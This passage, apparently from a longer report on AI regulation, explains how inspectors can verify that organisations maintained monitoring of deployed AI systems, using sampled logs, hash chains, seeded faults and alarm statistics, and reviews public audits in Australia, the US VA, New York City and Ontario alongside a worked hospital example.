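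The rule for federal agencies most directly makes continued use of an AI system depend on monitoring, but nobody outside the agency has to confirm that the monitoring took place. A regulator that issues permits can act more firmly, as California's did when it barred Waymo from freeways, though it did so after a series of incidents, not because Waymo had missed a monitoring deadline.

### Faster access and later checks

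The case for moving scrutiny to after release is that long trials delay useful systems and still can't show how a system will perform in every hospital. Approval can also rest on little evidence about patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices had a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some of the cleared devices only improve images, so their effect on deaths would be hard to measure. Even so, the shortage of evidence leaves much to learn after release.

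Suppose ten new tools await approval. Eight would each prevent ten injuries a month, and the other two would each cause twenty. A one-year trial of all ten would identify the two harmful tools and keep them off the market.

| Policy | Injuries prevented by early use of the good tools | Injuries caused by the harmful tools | Net benefit compared with a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and monitoring removes the harmful tools after three months | 960 | 120 | 840 fewer injuries |
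| Release now without monitoring, after one year | 960 | 480 | 480 fewer injuries |
| Release now without monitoring, after two years | 960 | 960 | None |
| Release now without monitoring, after three years | 960 | 1,440 | 480 more injuries |

Early release is clearly better if monitoring works. Without monitoring, the benefit disappears after two years and the harm keeps growing. The calculation generously assumes that a trial would catch both harmful tools. But it also assumes that monitoring could catch them, which requires enough labelled cases and someone with the authority to withdraw a tool.

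Harvey argues that the shift will help patients and developers only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, points out that the AI Act requires monitoring even though NIST's report found no validated methods or agreed measures for it. The Commission's guidance might narrow this gap, but developers won't have it until shortly before the duties start.

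Money for enforcement is just as uncertain. The amended AI Act requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, which helps pay for successful cases but not for routine checks on companies that turn out to comply.

The less often authorities check, the larger fines must be to work. In the earlier example, monitoring cost an organisation $40,000 a year more than it saved, because most of the harm fell on others. If an authority had a 1% chance each year of discovering that monitoring had stopped, the fine would have to exceed $4 million to make monitoring the cheaper choice. If the chance were 20%, a fine of just over $200,000 would be enough. A regulator with too few inspectors would need very large fines, which it might hesitate to impose on a hospital.

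## What would show that monitoring was maintained

A regulator can act on a lapse in monitoring only if it can find the lapse. Suppose an inspector visits the hypothetical hospital in January, and the managers say they monitored the deterioration model throughout the previous year. Their statement combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could be false |
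|---|---|---|
| A plan existed | A dated document that lists measures, alarm thresholds and responsible people | The committee approved the launch and left monitoring for later |
| The monitoring ran without gaps | A record for every day, with a reason for each gap | The analyst left in May and nobody took over |
| It could have caught a serious fault | Tests in which known faults set off the alarm | The monthly check counted alerts but never looked for missed patients |
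| Its alarms led to action | Dated decisions and repairs that match the alarms | Alarms went to an email address that nobody read |

### A plan on one date and a year of operation

Accountants already distinguish between a plan and its operation when they audit companies that handle other people's data. Their SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports cover a company's controls, such as its procedures for keeping data secure. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed and in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, usually 6 to 12 months, according to Wolters Kluwer (2022).

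Auditors do this by sampling. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* describes fieldwork on a sample of days across the period. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an auditor picks some of a company's former employees and confirms that the company cut off their access and recorded it. The report describes the auditor's tests and their results, so a reader can judge how thorough the tests were.

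If an inspector did only the equivalent of a Type 1 report at the hospital on 1 March, and the checks stopped when the analyst who ran them left on 2 March, the report would still be correct but would not be useful evidence about the rest of the year. The equivalent of a Type 2 report would probably reveal the lapse.

Even a Type 2 report may not show that monitoring could have caught a fault. If the hospital's control is that an analyst reviews recall every month, an auditor can confirm that 12 reviews took place without checking whether any could have revealed a ten-point fall in recall. The Journal of Accountancy lists the SOC 2 criteria as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None of these specifically covers whether a medical model's predictions are right. A hospital that receives a clean Type 2 report from its vendor should therefore check which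 controls the auditor tested.

### What the inspector should ask for

Each useful record has a weakness that a dishonest or hurried organisation could exploit.

| Record | How someone could fake it | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by month | Count only the patients who reached the log | Compare the log with the hospital's list of admissions |
| Gaps, with reasons | Fill in the missing days afterwards | Recalculate randomly chosen days from the logged data |
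| Version history | Leave out a small update | Compare it with the vendor's release records |
| Alarm thresholds fixed in advance | Loosen a threshold after a bad month and backdate the change | Compare the plan with a copy that an outsider has held since before the year began |
| All alarms, including false ones | Delete embarrassing alarms or invent harmless ones | Rerun the alarm rule on the logged results |
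| Decisions, with names and dates | Write them all up the week before the inspection | Match them to emails, repair requests and software changes, and interview the people named |
| Budget and staffing | List staff who spent their time on other work | Compare timesheets with the hours that the checks need |

Coverage is the share of a system's real decisions that monitoring could have examined. If a doctor reads the notes of a random tenth of patients, coverage is still 100% as long as every patient could have been chosen. Yearly averages can hide a serious gap. If a hospital's log fails for nine days in July, coverage is about 71% for that month but about 98% for the year.

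An organisation also needs a complete list of its systems, because it can have perfect records for one model and none for another. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes an audit of ten government agencies with significant AI use in the Australian state of New South Wales. All ten kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI that they had formally assessed. According to City & State (2026), a state audit noted that New York City relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. An inspector can look for unlisted systems in purchase records and network traffic.

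Staffing records can show that checks were not done. The doctor's monthly review of 160 unflagged patients should take 320 hours a year, at 10 minutes per patient. If the timesheets show only 40 hours, the doctor had time to read the notes of at most 240 of the year's 1,920 patients.

The alarm thresholds need to be dated before the results come in, because people can usually find a standard that their results meet. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that its false positive rates differed by race, and the developer replied that it was fair by another standard, calibration across groups. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they had not agreed on a standard beforehand. To prevent such disputes, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation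 contract", in which an organisation writes down what claim its data should support, and under what conditions, before anyone interprets the results.

Some missing records are easy to find from paperwork alone. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists typical gaps under the EU's AI Act, including systems that have passed careful tests but have no live monitoring, thresholds defined only as "better than baseline", and logs that don't identify the software version. The paper's program looks for these gaps in an organisation's answers to a compliance questionnaire. On 41 answers about nine systems, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Such a program could save an inspector time, but it can't check whether the answers are true.

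### Checking that nobody rewrote the log

The inspector can check the monitoring records for randomly chosen days. For each day, the hospital supplies the raw log, and the inspector recalculates how many alerts the model raised, how late the laboratory results were and whether any measure passed its threshold. These findings should match what staff recorded at the time. The inspector should use the inputs in the log, not the patients' current records.

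The more days an inspector samples, the more likely the sample is to include invented records. If staff invented the records for 30 days of the year, a random sample of 12 days has about a 65% chance of including at least one of those days, and a sample of 30 has about a 93% chance. The inspector also needs to compare the log with a separate record, such as the phone system's record of alerts, because someone who invented a whole day's log could make its figures consistent.

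A hash chain makes it harder to change records after the fact. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)*

Here *H* is the program that calculates the hash, and *hᵢ* is the hash of entry *i*. If someone in December adds a missing check for 3 March, the hash of that entry and every hash after it will change.

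A hospital that controls the whole log could alter an entry and hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes. It can prevent this by sending the latest hash every day to somebody outside, such as the regulator. The inspector then recalculates the chain and compares it with the outsider's copies. If the hospital sends a hash only once a month, staff can rewrite up to a month of entries before the next one goes out.

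A chain shows that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. A program that records "recall check complete" every night without checking anything would still produce a valid chain. The inspector would have to reconstruct some days to discover this.

### When a year without alarms is suspicious

A monitor that has stopped and a model that is working well can look identical, since neither produces any alarms. Suppose the hospital checks 20 independent measures every month, and each check has a 3% chance of a false alarm. It makes 240 checks a year, so even if nothing is wrong it should expect:

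*240 × 0.03 = 7.2 alarms*

The chance of a year with no alarms is 0.97²⁴⁰, or about 0.07%. If the managers report such a year, the inspector should suspect that the monitor was off, someone deleted the alarms, or the thresholds are much looser than the plan claims.

The result depends heavily on the measures being independent, and many are not, because a late laboratory feed affects several at once. If the 20 measures behave like only five independent ones, the chance of a silent year is about 16%, which is too high to justify accusing anyone of a lapse. The calculation also can't detect a short lapse. Even with 20 independent measures, three months of silence has a 16% chance, and it takes about five months for the chance to fall below 5%. A simpler safeguard is to have the monitor record every check, including those that find nothing, so that a missing entry reveals a lapse within a day.

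Dismissing too many alarms can also be a sign of poor monitoring. With no real faults, the hospital would have 15 or more alarms in less than 1% of years. If it had 15 and staff dismissed them all as chance, they probably ignored at least one real problem.

A monitor can also run perfectly and measure the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures in which every measurement looks normal while the system is failing. In one example, from a study by Pandey, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods, so an accuracy alarm would not have gone off, even though the variety of the system's outputs fell to less than a sixth of what it had been.

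Bajaj collected 36 public incidents that could be verified from sources such as court documents and companies' own accounts, and classified 53% as silent. That figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because a fault that an alarm reveals within minutes is less likely to end up in court, so the collection probably contains too many silent ones. But Bajaj usefully distinguishes failures that no available measurement could have revealed from those that a known check would have caught. An inspector can reasonably blame an organisation for not installing such a check.

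### Planting faults on purpose

The most direct way to find out whether monitoring could catch a fault is to seed one, which means deliberately placing a known error in the monitored data. At the hospital, an analyst could add a fictional patient who deteriorates with no alert, then check whether the monthly figures count the case as a miss. The analyst could also delete the laboratory results from a copy of last month's log and run the monitor on that copy. Neither test should affect real patients, as long as the fictional records never reach clinicians or the vendor's retraining data.

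Suppose the hospital plants 60 faults and catches all of them. If the monitor really missed a share *p* of such faults, the chance of a perfect result would be:

*(1 − p)⁶⁰*

If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of a test result this good would be 4.6%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. Smaller tests give much weaker assurance.

| Seeded faults, all caught | Miss rate is below this, with 95% confidence |
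|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the hospital misses one of the 60, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%.

The figure applies only to faults like the ones planted. Catching 60 missing laboratory feeds doesn't show whether staff would notice a drop in recall for patients with kidney disease. If the hospital plants ten faults of each of six kinds and catches them all, it can be confident only that it misses less than 26% of any one kind. The faults also need to differ from one another, because running the same fault 60 times on the same data is closer to one test than to 60.

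Monitoring should miss some faults that are hard to detect. Suppose an analyst copies the monthly logs and removes a random one in eight of the correct alerts from each copy, which lowers recall from 80% to 70%. With 100 deteriorations a month, the hospital's alarm should sound for about 42 out of 60 altered copies. If the hospital reports that it caught all 60, then probably either somebody knew which logs had been altered or the alarm threshold isn't the one in the plan.

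Seeded faults should also test the staff. The test should count as a success only if the program flags the fictional patient, the alarm reaches the right person, and that person begins to investigate. Staff will be more alert if they know a test is coming, so the inspector should plant some faults without warning them.

### What inspectors have found

Public auditors have begun to look for this kind of evidence, and in several cases they have found little. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models of its own in use. The auditors examined the 14 models deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, most of which estimated the risk that taxpayers or their agents had misreported something. They compared the tax office's documents and explanations with published standards.

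| Evidence for the 14 models | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| Business approval before launch | 14 |
| Signed record that the model ran successfully in a test | 12 |
| Technical measures of performance | 1 |
| Ongoing monitoring of performance | 0 |

The tax office had therefore kept far better records of launches than of what happened afterwards. The testing wasn't thorough either, since the auditors found no performance standards that a model had to meet before launch. The tax office said that measures were hard to develop for ten of the models, which look for patterns in unlabelled data. This difficulty doesn't explain why the office had no evidence of monitoring the models' effects on its work, such as staff hours saved. All 14 models had been in use for less than a year, so longer-term evaluation might still have followed.

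Two older models for checking work expenses did have results. Officers adjusted at least one claim in more than 97% of the cases the models selected. This is a form of precision, so it doesn't measure how many wrong claims the models missed. The office had measured a baseline before it introduced the models but left it out of its regular reports, so readers couldn't see whether the models had improved anything.

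The office also couldn't find advice from its own internal auditors, who had told a committee in March 2022 that they had identified gaps in its oversight of AI. The office agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations and planned to have a model register and performance monitoring in place by December 2026.

American inspectors found a similar lack of records in veterans' hospitals. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, covers two general-purpose chatbots that the VA offers its staff for work with patient information. The inspectors interviewed leaders, read policies, messages and minutes, and looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared. Of these, 79 were for clinical work, mostly writing notes. Nobody at the department could measure how widely staff used the chatbots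 for patients' care.

The inspectors also searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. A study they cite found that 1.5% of a chatbot's output in clinical notes was invented, and that 44% of those inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. It seems unlikely that staff at a large hospital system used such tools without a single reportable mistake. A better explanation is that the reporting form had no category for AI, and that the notes weren't labelled to show which ones a chatbot had helped write. A safety manager could report harm to a patient without realising that AI was involved. For the same reason, the department can't go back and count the errors.

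The department had a plan for a similar tool, software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. It classed that software as "high-impact", so the rules for federal agencies required testing and continued monitoring. Staff used the chatbots for much the same work, but the department did not class them as high-impact and so avoided the duty to monitor them. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text.

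The inspectors first warned of the risk in January 2026, in a memorandum titled *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The department then brought its patient safety staff into its oversight of AI and began work on a reporting category. It has promised guidance on testing and monitoring by April 2027. The guidance would show only that a plan exists, so somebody will have to check later whether hospitals follow it.

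The New York State comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, came closest to a test with seeded faults. It examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces a law on software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have the software independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software. The state auditors checked the city's monitoring of employers, not the software itself.

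*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes how the auditors interviewed officials, read procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had received very few real complaints, but the test calls suggest that this was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

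The auditors also repeated the department's review of the published bias audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had caught about 6% of them. Even if only five were real, it would have missed four. The department hadn't used its own formal review procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

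The department didn't routinely check whether employers had renewed their yearly audits either, so an employer could have published one audit and stopped. It agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including a promise to track the yearly audits. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to fully investigate the possible violations, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is an unconvincing reason, since the audit had just shown that the department's methods were poor at finding it.

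These three inspections show that an outsider can find a lapse with simple methods, such as asking for records, searching a database and making phone calls. They aren't evidence of how common such lapses are, because auditors may choose agencies where they expect problems.

### Complete files and unsafe systems

An organisation can produce excellent files and still run a dangerous system. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives an example. The Canadian province had approved 20 vendors of software that drafts doctors' notes. Vendors were supposed to supply security documents, such as SOC 2 reports, or say when they would. Eleven supplied no outside audit report but declared that they had the necessary documents. Officials checked whether the SOC 2 Type 2 reports they received were on time and listed any exceptions, but not whether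 the reports covered the risks of AI.

All 20 approved software products made at least one error when their vendors ran them on two simulated consultations. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information. Yet the accuracy of the notes counted for only 20 of 530 points, and a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. The vendors also ran the test on their own premises and merely promised that they hadn't edited the results. These checks came before deployment, but an inspector of monitoring could make the same mistake by giving points for documents instead of results.

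A stronger version of the objection is that records can make a faulty system look trustworthy. Bajaj discusses Horizon, an accounting system the British Post Office used from 1999. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The Post Office had logs and audits, but these relied on Horizon's figures being correct. A log of a system's own outputs can't show that they are wrong, so an evidence file needs at least one independent check, such as doctors' reviews of a random sample of patients.

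Organisations may also game whatever the inspector measures. Staff can invent seven harmless alarms a year if inspectors are suspicious of too few, or plant only easy faults if inspectors count seeded faults. Vadlamani and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars performed well in official emissions tests and much worse on the road because their software recognised the tests. The inspector can make gaming harder by changing the faults every year, keeping some of them secret and recalculating alarms from raw data. Gaming will still be possible, particularly if the hospital, the vendor and the outsider who holds the hashes collude.

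The cost depends on how much the hospital already does. Suppose planting and checking 60 faults takes 30 hours a year, monthly meetings of three people take 72, and helping the inspector takes 36. At $100 an hour, those 138 hours cost about $14,000, on top of the monitoring itself. This seems reasonable for a model that 24,000 patients a year depend on, but excessive for an appointment scheduler. The inspector could check the scheduler's records only if something went wrong.

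The file may contain patients' details, the vendor's trade secrets and information that would help an attacker, but it is better to limit who sees it than to have no file. An inspector can read the raw log at the hospital and take away only counts. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which trusted outside auditors get partial access to a system under controlled conditions. The daily hashes are safe to share if the software adds a long random number to each entry before calculating its hash. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against the hash.

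Restricted access means patients and the public have to trust the inspector. SOC 2 reports have the same weakness. Wolters Kluwer notes that they are generally only for readers who understand the company and its controls. The hospital could publish a one-page summary of its coverage, the number of alarms, the results of the seeded faults and any unexplained gaps. Its lawyers may object that the summary would help patients sue. A regulator could address this by requiring every hospital to publish one, so that a careful hospital isn't the only one with a visible record of faults.

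### One year's file at the hospital

The table sets out an invented file for the deterioration model, along with the results of the inspector's checks.

| Claim | What the file contains | What the inspector found |
|---|---|---|
| A plan existed | A plan dated 10 December, with 20 measures, a recall alarm at 72 or fewer catches per 100 deteriorations, a named lead and a deputy | The plan matched a hash that the regulator had received on 11 December |
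| The monitoring ran without gaps | Log entries for 23,419 of 24,000 patients (97.6%), with one gap of nine days in July | The total matched the list of admissions, and 30 random days gave the same results when recalculated |
| It could have caught a serious fault | 60 seeded faults, all caught: 20 missing laboratory feeds, 20 undelivered alerts and 20 large falls in recall | Staff also caught five faults that the inspector planted without warning |
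| Its alarms led to action | Nine alarms, of which staff judged seven false and two real | All nine had a dated decision, and emails and repair requests confirmed the dates |

Seven false alarms is almost exactly what the hospital should expect from 240 checks. The inspector still reads the reasons for dismissing each alarm, because one could have pointed to a real fault.

One real alarm came in July, when the log's storage filled up. The monitor reported missing entries on the second day, but the lead was on holiday and the deputy didn't have the authority to order more storage, so the gap lasted nine days instead of two. About 29 patients would normally deteriorate in that time. The hospital later compared its patient records with the phone system's list of alerts and found that 23 of the 29 had had an alert, which is close to the usual recall. It has since given the deputy the authority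 to order storage.

The other real alarm was for October, when the model caught only 69 of 100 deteriorations. Staff got the figure on 4 November, and the next day the senior doctor on duty lowered the score at which the model raises an alert. On 9 November the team traced the fault to a software update that had stopped the model from receiving one laboratory's results. The version history and the vendor's release records both date the update to 30 September. The vendor supplied a fix, which the hospital tested on logged cases and put into use on 2 December.

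The inspector should ask why nobody noticed the missing results for over a month when the hospital had caught all 20 of its seeded laboratory faults. Every seeded fault cut off all the laboratories at once, while the update cut off only one, which handled a small share of the tests. The perfect score was therefore genuine, but it came from faults that were too easy to detect. Next year's plan should count results from each laboratory separately, and the seeded faults should include the loss of a single laboratory.

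The five secret faults are too few to estimate a miss rate. But if staff usually ignored half of the alarms they weren't expecting, they would have had only a 3% chance of responding to all five.

The file's evidence is weakest for small groups of patients, such as those with kidney disease, for whom a ten-point fall in recall could have gone unnoticed all year. The hospital could pool their results over the year, which would give about 120 deteriorations, or share data with other hospitals that use the same model. Until it does, the inspector can conclude that the hospital maintained its monitoring for patients as a whole, apart from a nine-day gap, but not that it would have caught a moderate fault affecting only patients with kidney disease.
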